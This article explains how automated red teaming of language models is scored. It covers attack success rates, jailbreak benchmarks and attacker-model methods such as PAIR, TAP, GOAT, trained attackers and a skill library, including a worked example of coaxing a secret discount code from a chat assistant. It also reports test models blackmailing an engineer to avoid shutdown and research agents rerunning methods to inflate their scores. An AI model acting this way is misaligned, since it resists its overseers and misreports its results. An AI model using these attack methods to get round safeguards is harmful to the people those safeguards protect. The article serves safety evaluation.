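# Scoring automated red teaming: attacker objectives and fixed prompt lists

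## What is an attack success rate a rate of?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces it to Cold War simulations of the 1960s, in which the US military tried to anticipate Soviet threats. Computer security adopted the practice, and AI developers borrowed it from there. Red teaming a chatbot or an AI agent (a model that can take actions, such as sending email or placing orders) means trying to get it to do something its makers have forbidden. The meaning of the term has broadened considerably. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed recent industry cases and the research literature and concluded that its precise meaning is still unclear.

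Testers often summarize the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of objectives or prompts for which a judge finds that the attack succeeded, under a stated counting rule. Much of the confusion about ASR comes from the difference between counting objectives and counting prompts.

### A shop assistant with a secret

Suppose an online shop runs a chat assistant whose instructions include a staff discount code and a rule never to reveal it. The shop wants to know whether a customer could talk the assistant into giving the code away.

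The *target model* is the assistant together with any safeguards around it, such as a filter that scans its replies. The *attacker objective* is the outcome to bring about, here obtaining the code, stated independently of any particular prompt. The *success criterion* is the rule for which replies or actions count as reaching the objective, and the *judge* is the person, program or model that applies the rule. If the criterion is that the code appears letter for letter in a reply, the judge can be a short program. If the criterion is that an order went through at the staff price, the judge can be a *state check*, a program that inspects what changed in the test environment, here the order records. A vaguer criterion, such as "the assistant gave away something useful about the code", requires a human or language model as judge, and such judges make mistakes. A judge's *false-positive rate*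 is the share of real failures that it labels as successes, as when the assistant makes up a code and the judge accepts it as real. Its *true-positive rate* is the share of real successes that it labels as successes.

One way to test the assistant is with a *fixed prompt list*. The testers write twenty prompts in advance, each asking for the code in a different way, and send each one once, unchanged, whatever the assistant replies. If it refuses nineteen times and gives the code once, the attack success rate is 1 in 20, or 5%.

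The other way is to give the objective to an *attacker model*, a second AI model that the testers have instructed or trained to make the target produce the outcome, and let it write the messages. It can send up to twenty, which is its *query budget*. It revises each message based on the last refusal, which makes this an *adaptive attack*. (The term also covers attacks that someone has revised because they know how the target's defences work.) A *feedback judge* may score the replies to guide the search, while a *final judge* decides the result that the testers report. The same program can do both jobs. The assistant produces the outcome in reply to the fourteenth message, and the attacker stops. It has achieved one objective out of one, so the attack success rate is 100%.

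So the same assistant scores 5% and 100%, and both figures are correct. The 5% is the share of prompts that succeeded. The 100% means only that the attacker achieved its one objective, and it becomes an informative rate only when the testers repeat the exercise over many objectives. For example, an attacker that tries to obtain secrets from fifty shops and succeeds with thirty has a rate of 60%.

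The two tests used different attacks, because the list was fixed in advance while the attacker model could adapt. They also counted success differently, and that alone can produce the whole gap. The list would also have scored 100% if the testers had checked only whether any of its twenty prompts obtained the code, and the attacker would have scored 7% if they had divided its one success by its fourteen messages.

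Real prompt lists make it harder to see the difference between the share of prompts that succeed and the share of objectives achieved, because each prompt usually asks for something different. Each prompt is then its own objective, and the two shares are equal. Once someone tries a second prompt for the same objective, the shares can differ, and an attack success rate is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one it is.

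### Objectives reached, or attacks that worked

A published attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of attack *goals* that the attacks met, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term misleading for this reason in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, though even they describe the ASR a few pages earlier as the fraction of attacks judged successful.

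Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version out as a formula. (A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it ought to refuse.) In words it comes to this:

ASR = (objectives for which the judge accepts at least one of up to K responses) ÷ (objectives tested)

With K = 1 the result is a *one-shot rate*, in which each objective gets one attempt and one sampled response. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and the forbidden answer on the next. With a larger K the result is a *best-of-K rate*, in which an objective counts as reached if any of K attempts succeeds, regardless of how many failed first.

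A rate published without its K is therefore almost impossible to interpret. VentureBeat's report on the safety document that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 gives two rates for the model in a graphical interface with no added safeguards: 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing both. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for the later Claude Opus 5 in another test, and the number of attempts is part of that result.

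Some studies do count attacks. Most of these are public competitions, where hundreds of people send as many messages as they like and the organisers record every one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 464 participants and 13 target models. The participants used *indirect prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from its user's task. The organisers divided successful attacks by all attempts, which gave a rate of 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. They also counted objectives, which they called "behaviours", and found that participants had achieved all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13 (35.1%) against Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini looks seventeen times as vulnerable as Claude by attempts but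 a little under three times as vulnerable by objectives, so the choice of denominator changes the comparison between models as well as the rates themselves.

An attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in that contest could try an attack, read the reply, and submit the attack for judging only if the reply seemed promising. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of those submitted.

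The share of attempts that succeed is also a weak measure because it depends on who takes part. An unskilled contestant who sends a thousand messages that fail lowers the rate without making the model any less vulnerable. When many people take part, this rate can be far from the rate by objective, as it was in an earlier contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models, and a little over 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. Yet every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour, so the rate by objective was 100%.

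### Templates and replays

Many tests fall between a plain list and a live search. Testers can take a list of forbidden requests and wrap each one in a jailbreak template, which is ready-made text that can be used with any request. The messages are fixed, but someone else developed the template through trial and error. Testers can also let an attacker search for prompts that work against one model, then send those prompts unchanged to another. This is *static replay*, which means sending previously written or previously successful attacks again without adapting them.

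Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, ran all of these against OpenAI's GPT-4, starting from the same 100 objectives. An attacker model with a budget of 90 queries per objective achieved 48% of them. Ten popular templates from a website succeeded 3% of the time on average. Attacks that had worked on Vicuna, a small open model, succeeded 27% of the time when replayed on GPT-4.

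These three scores are on different scales, so the 48% for live search and the 3% for templates don't show that live search is sixteen times as good. The 48% is a best-of-90 rate. The 3% is an average over ten templates tried separately, so it doesn't show how many objectives the ten would have reached together. The 27% is a share of prompts that had already beaten Vicuna, so it excludes every objective on which the attacker failed against Vicuna. Arithmetic can correct for some of this. Ten templates that average 3% each can together reach at most about 30% of the objectives, and fewer if they tend to succeed on the same ones. The live attacker still comes out ahead, but by much less than a factor of sixteen.

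An earlier paper by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, shows how the counting rule affects the rate within a single replay experiment. They computed strings of text on open models, appended them to 388 harmful requests, and sent the results to GPT-4 without adapting the strings to it. The bare requests succeeded 8.0% of the time. The rate was 34.5% with the best single string computed on Vicuna alone, and 46.9% when a request counted as a success if any of several strings worked.

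Dziemian and colleagues also used replay to produce a third set of figures for the injection contest. They picked 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model and sent them to all the models again.

| Target model | Share of contest attempts that succeeded | Share of behaviours reached at least once | Share of replayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 100% | 45% |
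| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 35.1% | 2.5% |

The replay column is higher than the attempts column because the organisers had already discarded the failed attacks. All three columns put the two models in the same order, but a reader who saw "45%" in one report and "8.5%" in another could reasonably think that Gemini had changed.

### Finding failures and measuring them

The researchers who started this work mostly wanted to collect failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flagged 3.7% of the replies as offensive, which gave them 18,444 failures. They then trained the question-writer by rewarding it for drawing offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40%, although the chatbot hadn't changed. The trained question-writer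 had found an approach that worked and repeated it so often that 78% of its questions contained the same word. The first batch may well be more useful to someone fixing the chatbot, because its failures are more varied, even though its success rate is about a tenth as high.

In the same year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) used human attackers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid 324 crowdworkers to provoke Anthropic's models and collected 38,961 attacks. The workers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and the researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Models prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless were not significantly harder for the crowdworkers to attack than plain ones. This puzzled the researchers, because such prompting had looked effective in their earlier tests with fixed evaluations. The result was an early sign that the two kinds of test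 can give different results for the same safeguard.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published AdvBench, a benchmark that includes 500 harmful instructions, and made the ASR its main metric. Researchers could then compare attacks on a shared list, and Nguyen and colleagues were still using 50 of its requests in 2026.

Finding failures and measuring them require different evidence. If the shop's owner learns that somebody got the code out of the assistant, it doesn't matter whether that took one message or a thousand, because the code is no longer secret. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof". The owner needs a rate only for other questions, such as whether a rival assistant would be safer or whether last week's fix helped.

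Microsoft's red team makes a similar distinction. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks make it easy to compare models on common data but cover only harms that someone has already thought of, whereas red teaming can find new ones. They also point out that getting one harmful response to a prompt doesn't show how likely that response is. To test an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt fifty times and labelled the pictures by hand.

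A test with no failures proves less when the failures it looks for are rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a model that responds harmlessly to all 520 prompts on a list. If we are comparing a harm rate of 1 prompt in 100 with a rate of 1 in 200, this result cuts the odds on the higher rate to about a fourteenth of what they were, which is strong evidence. If we are comparing 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 2,000, it only multiplies the odds by 0.77. Kaur also finds that a test with no failures, however long the list, is almost no evidence about whether any attack could make the model produce the harm, while one reproduced failure is strong evidence that an attack can.

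Kaur also objects to treating a harm rate as a property of the model. The rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumptions about the attacker and how testers sample responses, and changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) had similar worries in *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, and concluded that success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. Their 2026 paper is more permissive, allowing a comparison when the two rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. Their example of the first condition failing is comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate, which would not show that the new drug is better.

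## How does a fixed prompt list test a model, and what does it miss?

A fixed prompt list tests a model much as a written exam tests a student. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, is a good example to follow from start to finish. It is large and still in use, and *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly every step of it.

### From harm categories to a grade

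Testers first decide which harms to look for. AILuminate has twelve categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy, and medical or legal advice given without a disclaimer, but it leaves out social bias. Other testers start with AI companies' usage policies. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of five providers and kept six categories that all five forbid.

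MLCommons hired three companies to write prompts as two imaginary users would. One user asks for the harmful thing outright, and the other knows a little about AI safety and offers a simple pretext. Neither is an expert who studies the replies and tries again. MLCommons then drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, with 1,000 per category in each. Developers can practise on one set, while MLCommons keeps the other confidential and uses it for grading.

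The testers also have to fix everything besides the prompt that can change the reply, such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), how randomly the model picks its words, and the maximum length of the reply. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that changing the permitted length alone could change an attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge was a simple search for set phrases. They fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also made the model choose the most likely next token every time, so that the same prompt always gets the same reply. This makes the test repeatable, but it examines only one of the many replies that real users might get.

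Software then sends each prompt and stores the reply. AILuminate sends no follow-up messages. A panel of language models checks each reply for violations of the written standard, and people review a small sample. MLCommons won't reveal which models are on the panel, because a developer could use the same models as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe system.

Finally, AILuminate calculates the violation rate, which is the percentage of replies that the panel judged to violate the standard, and converts it into one of five grades, mostly by comparing it with the rate of a reference system. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the higher of their violation rates as the reference. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate, "Fair" means up to 3 times, and "Poor" means 3 times or more. A model's grade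 can therefore change even if its replies stay the same. For example, a model with a violation rate of 2.5% is Good when the reference rate is 2%, but becomes Fair if small open models improve and the reference rate falls to 1%.

The top grade, "Excellent", is absolute and requires a violation rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 replies. Ghosh and colleagues tuned their judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless replies. If it flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, a perfectly safe model would score right at the threshold. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* notes that no system has earned an Excellent on either that benchmark or the original.

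### The lists evaluators use

Four older lists still shape the field. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test whether a single attack string could defeat a model's refusals across many different requests. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because earlier papers evaluated attacks in incompatible ways, of which they counted at least nine. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) created *JailbreakBench* so that researchers would share the prompts behind their published success rates. Souly and colleagues thought many reported jailbreaks produced useless answers, so they wrote StrongREJECT's questions to have specific answers that a grader could check.

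| List | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings | Testing attacks that work across many requests |
| HarmBench (2024) | 510 behaviours: 200 standard, 100 copyright, 100 with added context, 110 with images | Comparing attacks and defences under the same settings |
| JailbreakBench (2024) | 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless twins | Reproducing and ranking attacks and defences |
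| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 prompts in six categories | Measuring whether a jailbroken answer is useful |
| AILuminate v1.0 (2025) | 12,000 practice and 12,000 confidential prompts | Grading chat systems for developers and buyers |

The four older lists are lists of objectives. Zou and colleagues chose instructions that most safety-trained models already refuse when asked directly, to see what an attack would add. In HarmBench, too, an attack method turns each behaviour into one or more test prompts, which the evaluator then sends to the model. A model's "HarmBench score" therefore means little unless the writer says which attack produced the prompts, or that there was none. An attacker model can also take its objectives from the same list, so a static test and a live search may cover the same harms and differ only in how they try to elicit them.

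Evaluators use only a few of the available lists. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as a standardized benchmark, and Cisco (2026) lists HarmBench and AILuminate among the widely used ones. MLCommons offers AILuminate in English and French and has added a draft jailbreak version. In a study published in August 2026 and discussed below, researchers at Anthropic used HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT together.

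### What a list does well

Fixed prompt lists are quick and cheap to run. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their prompts and score the replies in about 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. Anyone with the list and the settings can repeat the test after every change to a model.

Using the same prompts each time also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prompts on an old and a new version of a model, and the old version fails on 50 and the new one on 35. If each version had received its own random set of prompts, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, even if the versions were equally safe. Because both received the same prompts, the developer can use a paired comparison, which ignores every prompt on which both did well or both failed. Suppose both versions failed on 30 prompts, only the old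 one failed on 20, and only the new one failed on 5. If the versions were equally safe, those last 25 prompts should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen only about one time in 250. The comparison also identifies the five regressions, the prompts that the old version handled safely and the new one doesn't.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but on some lists they aren't. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 instructions in AdvBench ask how to make a bomb. A model that learns to refuse that one request can improve its score by almost five percentage points.

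A recent test shows that models can get very different results on the same prompt list. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe a test they ran in September 2026 at Scale AI, which red-teams models for AI developers and other clients. They sent six models 1,849 human-written prompts, each a single message. The prompts covered eight attacker capabilities, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model judged each reply, marking it as a violation if it was meant for attack rather than defence and was specific enough to act on.

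The model with the most violations was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. It produced violations on 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts. Differences this large can't be sampling noise, but they may not be entirely due to the models' training. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a company offering a model through its own servers can add safeguards around it, while a downloaded model may run without any. For someone choosing a product, what matters is the combined result of the model and its safeguards.

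Scale AI's full scoring method is more detailed than these percentages. Graders first score what the user asked for, which Oathout and colleagues call the *request posture*. They score it from the prompt alone, because seeing a dangerous or harmless reply can make the request look more or less malicious than it was. Then they read the reply and score the *capability uplift*, which is how much closer it brought the user to causing harm. Working code gives more uplift than an explanation, for example, because the user still has to find a target but no longer has to write the code.

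The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. A working vulnerability scanner is a medium finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. The 44% comes from the judge's yes-or-no mark, so it doesn't show how many of those violations were critical.

Scoring the request separately also helps to catch a model that refuses too much. In cybersecurity, most of the people asking are developers, students and defenders, and a model that refused them all would have a violation rate of zero. Scale AI's testers write four versions of a request on the same topic and check that the model gets more cautious as the risk rises. JailbreakBench pairs harmful requests with harmless ones for the same reason. For instance, it pairs a request to plan a fraudulent charity with a question about past charity frauds. A violation rate is much easier to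 interpret alongside the share of harmless questions that the model answered.

### Prompts that aren't harmful

A violation rate also assumes that answering the prompts would be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this assumption for 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, ten for each of 16 categories that the big AI companies' policies restrict. Even without a jailbreak, the reported success rate ranged from 31% for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B. In some categories it reached 80% to 94%.

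Those numbers may overstate how unsafe the models were. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found many that no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid a model to answer. The adult-content category included questions about using dating apps and about how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks worked especially well in this category, with success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Because only one of the ten prompts was a clear violation, that result is very weak evidence about whether the ban works.

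A minority of harmless prompts can produce a high baseline. If 50 of the 160 were harmless, a model that answered those and refused the rest would score 31%, the same as Llama 2. This example is hypothetical, since Chouldechova and colleagues don't report how many prompts in the whole set are harmless, but it shows that a model could score 31% without answering any harmful prompts.

Bad prompts can also push the rate down. Souly and colleagues found one list with a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably never learned, and another with a question about whether the user's symptoms mean cancer that doesn't say what the symptoms are. No jailbreak can get a proper answer to either. If a list contains prompts like these as well as prompts that inflate the rate, the rate has a minimum even for the safest model and a maximum even for the best attack, and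 neither limit has anything to do with safety.

For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the latest models from the major providers refused and that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. This sensible filter removes most of the problem, but it also means that those models should score close to zero on the plain prompts, so a low score without a jailbreak is no evidence that they are unusually safe.

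### Training on the test

Once a list is public, its prompts can end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer can train against it on purpose. In either case the score may improve without the model becoming safer in general.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this at Anthropic. The test placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This is misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by a user, but the measurement problem is the same. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios cut the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers included more ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, but this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on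 a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a *user* facing an ethical dilemma, lowered the misbehaviour rate in the test just as much and also improved the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

The most thorough evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, get its scores on several public benchmarks, and try again. For jailbreaks, the agents worked to improve scores on HarmBench and on two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench.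 They could see the scores but never the test prompts. Chen and colleagues used StrongREJECT as a held-out test, which the agents didn't know about.

They measured progress as the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from refusing 60% of harmful requests to refusing 80% has closed half the gap to refusing all of them. The combined score for several benchmarks is the geometric mean of these improvements. It falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by raising one score and neglecting the others.

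The gains carried over to the held-out benchmark, where the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The improvements mostly held up in multi-turn audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to test another, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the benchmarks that the agents were optimising, Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. The methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Scores on a test of this fell for all ten behaviours, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them, including jailbreaks. Each drop was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten.

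Chen and colleagues got a very different result when they scored each agent on only one benchmark. Three teams of eight agents tried to make the same small model, Phi-4-mini, resist jailbreaks. One team was scored on HarmBench, one on JailbreakBench and one on StrongREJECT. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. On the refusal tests that a team hadn't been scored on, its winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents had found methods that improved scores on one list but barely helped on the others, even though all the lists are supposed to measure the same thing.

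Many of the methods that scored best simply taught the model to refuse. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On StrongREJECT, the disqualified methods closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for the ones that passed. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A developer who relied on a single list would have picked one of the disqualified methods.

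These agents had never seen a test prompt, so they can't have memorised any, but the scores alone gave them enough information to tune the model to one list. Keeping the prompts secret, which is the usual defence, therefore isn't enough. Testing on AILuminate's confidential set will expose a developer who has memorised the practice prompts. But both sets come from the same pool, with the same writers and the same two imaginary users, so a developer who has tuned a model to that style of prompt would probably do well on both. MLCommons seems aware of the risk. Its rules discourage techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and it keeps spare prompts to rotate in and check for overfitting. The study suggests that a stronger check would be to test the model on a list by different authors that wasn't used in its development.

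Repeated testing can also inflate a score through luck. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had simply rerun the same method, hoping for a better score. One such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. People can do this too, and they rarely report how many runs they made before publishing a score.

### Attackers who don't follow the list

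A fixed prompt list doesn't test how a model handles an attacker who reads a refusal and tries something else, even if the prompts are valid and nobody has trained on them. Ghosh and colleagues say that an expert using adaptive techniques on a specific model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies than AILuminate reports. In a pilot study by the company PRISM Eval, included in their paper, an automated search raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision.

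Adding jailbreaks to the list helps only up to a point. MLCommons tested 39 models for its draft jailbreak benchmark, and all of them did worse under attack than on the plain prompts. But PRISM Eval found that techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against another. A fixed set of jailbreaks is therefore harder for some models than for others, depending on which weaknesses its creators knew about. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues point out that replaying attacks developed on an undefended model against a defended one gives only a lower bound on the success rate that an attacker who knew about the defence could achieve.

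## How does a test work when an attacker model is given an objective?

In the shop example, an attacker model kept revising its messages until it obtained the discount code. Written out as a procedure, with a feedback judge to guide the search and a final judge to decide the result, the test looks like this:

```
for each objective:
    history = empty
    repeat until the query budget is spent:
        message = attacker(objective, history)
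        reply   = target(message)
        score   = feedback_judge(objective, reply)
        add message, reply and score to history
        if score meets the success criterion: stop
    result = final_judge(objective, history)
```

The stopping rule can change the result when the two judges disagree. If the feedback judge accepts a made-up discount code, the attacker stops with part of its budget unused, and a stricter final judge records a failure when one more message might have obtained the real code. If the feedback judge misses a real success, the attacker continues, and the success counts only if the final judge scores every reply, not just the last. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used a separate judge to score every reply after the attack was over. A separate judge also helps catch attackers that have learned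 to exploit the feedback judge's mistakes.

### PAIR

The base case is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), the attack that Chao and colleagues ran against GPT-4 with a budget of 90 queries. The attacker's instructions contain the objective, some worked examples, and a request to assess its previous attempt before writing another. The attacker has the full history of its attempts, while the target receives each message as if it came from a new user, with no record of its earlier refusals.

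PAIR divides its 90 queries into 30 separate streams of three messages each, so the attacker starts over often and revises little. Chao and colleagues chose many short streams because most successes came on the first or second message of a stream. In streams of more than 50 messages, the attacker did worse because it got stuck repeating itself.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a test in which an attack had to get past a monitor and also draw a harmful answer from the model. In that test, several adaptive steps did no better than repeating the first step. Some of the advantage of a live search over a fixed list may therefore come from making more attempts rather than from revising them, since best-of-K scoring counts a success if any of the K attempts works.

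### Trees and conversations

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. In each round of its method, TAP, the attacker writes four variations of every surviving candidate. A second model, the evaluator, removes variations that no longer request what the objective specifies. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10, with only a 10 counting as success. If nothing succeeds, the ten best-scoring candidates advance to the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per round and nothing removed.

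TAP succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo on 84% of 50 harmful requests, using an average of 22.5 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 44% with an average of 47.1. Mehrotra and colleagues then tested TAP with one part removed at a time. Its success rate fell to 48% when it generated only one variation per round. The rate fell to 72% when TAP didn't check for off-topic messages, and the average number of queries rose to 55.4.

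The off-topic check matters because a search can drift from its objective. An attacker looking for the staff code might end up asking how discount codes work in general, which the assistant will readily explain. If such candidates fill the ten places, they displace candidates that are still aimed at the objective. The Gemini researchers dealt with drift through the success criterion instead. Their judge compared each reply with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the *original* request, and the attack succeeded only if the reply was at least as harmful. A rewritten request that had become harmless would therefore fail.

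TAP's average query count is low, but its maximum is high. With four variations per prompt, ten prompts kept per round and ten rounds, it can send up to 340 messages for one objective, compared with PAIR's 90. Against Claude 3 Opus, a difficult target, TAP succeeded 60% of the time with an average of 116 queries, while PAIR succeeded 24% of the time with an average of 55. Some of that gap may be due to TAP's larger query budget rather than its better search.

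PAIR and TAP both look for a single message that works. Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT*, thought this was unlike how people use chatbots, so they built an attacker at Meta that holds a conversation of up to five turns. The target has the earlier turns in its context when it replies. Before each message, the attacker writes down what it observed in the last reply, how the conversation is progressing and which strategy to use next. No judge gives the attacker feedback along the way. A judge scores the conversation only after it ends, and counts it as a success if any reply was unsafe.

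GOAT's main results are attack success rates of 97% against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo on the 100 behaviours of JailbreakBench. In both cases, the attacker had up to ten conversations per objective, so it could send up to 50 messages for each one.

### Attackers that learn

In all three designs, the attacker is an ordinary language model following instructions. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained one for the job with reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for what works. Their algorithm is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. The attacker makes several separate attempts at the same objective, and a judge model gives each one a reward between 0 and 1. Training then depends on how each attempt did relative to its group:

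advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four attempts earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, the average is 0.2, and the last attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 while the others have about −0.6. Training makes messages like the last one more likely and messages like the others less likely. If all four earn the same reward, nothing changes, because the rewards don't show which messages work better.

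The main reward measures how far the target's reply met the objective. A second reward scores the attacker's messages for staying on the objective and following the strategy. This second reward drops to zero if the attacker seems to have written the forbidden answer itself instead of getting the target to write it, which was a common failure in multi-turn training. Each turn in multi-turn training also gets its own reward, so the attacker can learn which message was effective.

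Training raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small attacker model with 7 billion parameters, from 27.5% to 90.0% on unseen AdvBench objectives. The attacker held conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1, and a final judge that had played no part in the training scored the results. A larger attacker had success rates between 82% and 93% against three models that it had never trained against.

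However, the trained attackers settled on a narrow set of approaches, much as the question-writer trained by Perez and colleagues had done in 2022. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two published remedies, but neither solved the problem. A high success rate from such an attacker is good evidence that a weakness exists, but it gives little indication of how many others there are.

*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger effort, in which an attacker model trained by self-play against defending models. On tasks outside its training, the attacker had the highest average success rate of the approaches tested and did substantially better than human red-teamers. People may still find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses.

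An attacker can also improve without any retraining if it keeps notes. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, started with a library of 16 stored skills, each a written procedure for transforming a request. For each objective, a planner picks the most promising skill that it hasn't yet tried, using a score based on past results for the same category of harm:

skill's score = average past success + 0.45 × √(ln(all attempts in the category) ÷ attempts with this skill)

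The first term favours skills that have worked, and the second favours skills the planner has seldom used. With up to ten messages per objective, this method achieved an average of 72.0% of AdvBench objectives across eight targets. Choosing skills in random order achieved 63.9%, so using the notes added about eight percentage points.

In a second stage, the system returns to the objectives on which every skill it tried failed. It looks for patterns in the failures, writes new skills or combines old ones, and keeps any that succeeds on at least one unsolved objective. Against GPT-5.4, this stage raised the success rate from 13.9% to 62.5%, with up to 20 more attempts per unsolved objective.

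Shared notes make the attacker better at its five-hundredth objective than at its first, so the objectives are no longer independent trials. A test with 50 objectives would probably give a lower success rate than one with 500, even with the same attacker and target.

### Settings to fix before the test

None of these success rates means much without the settings behind it. The table gives the main ones for the five designs.

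| Design | Most messages per objective | Does the target remember earlier messages? | What guides the next message | Carried over between objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 90 | No | Replies and judge's scores | Nothing |
| TAP | 340 | No | Replies and judge's scores | Nothing |
| GOAT, ten conversations | 50 | Yes, within a conversation | Replies | Nothing |
| GRPO attacker, multi-turn | 5 | Yes | Replies | What it learned in training |
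| JailbreakSkill, first stage | 10 | No | Judge's scores for each skill | Record of which skills worked |

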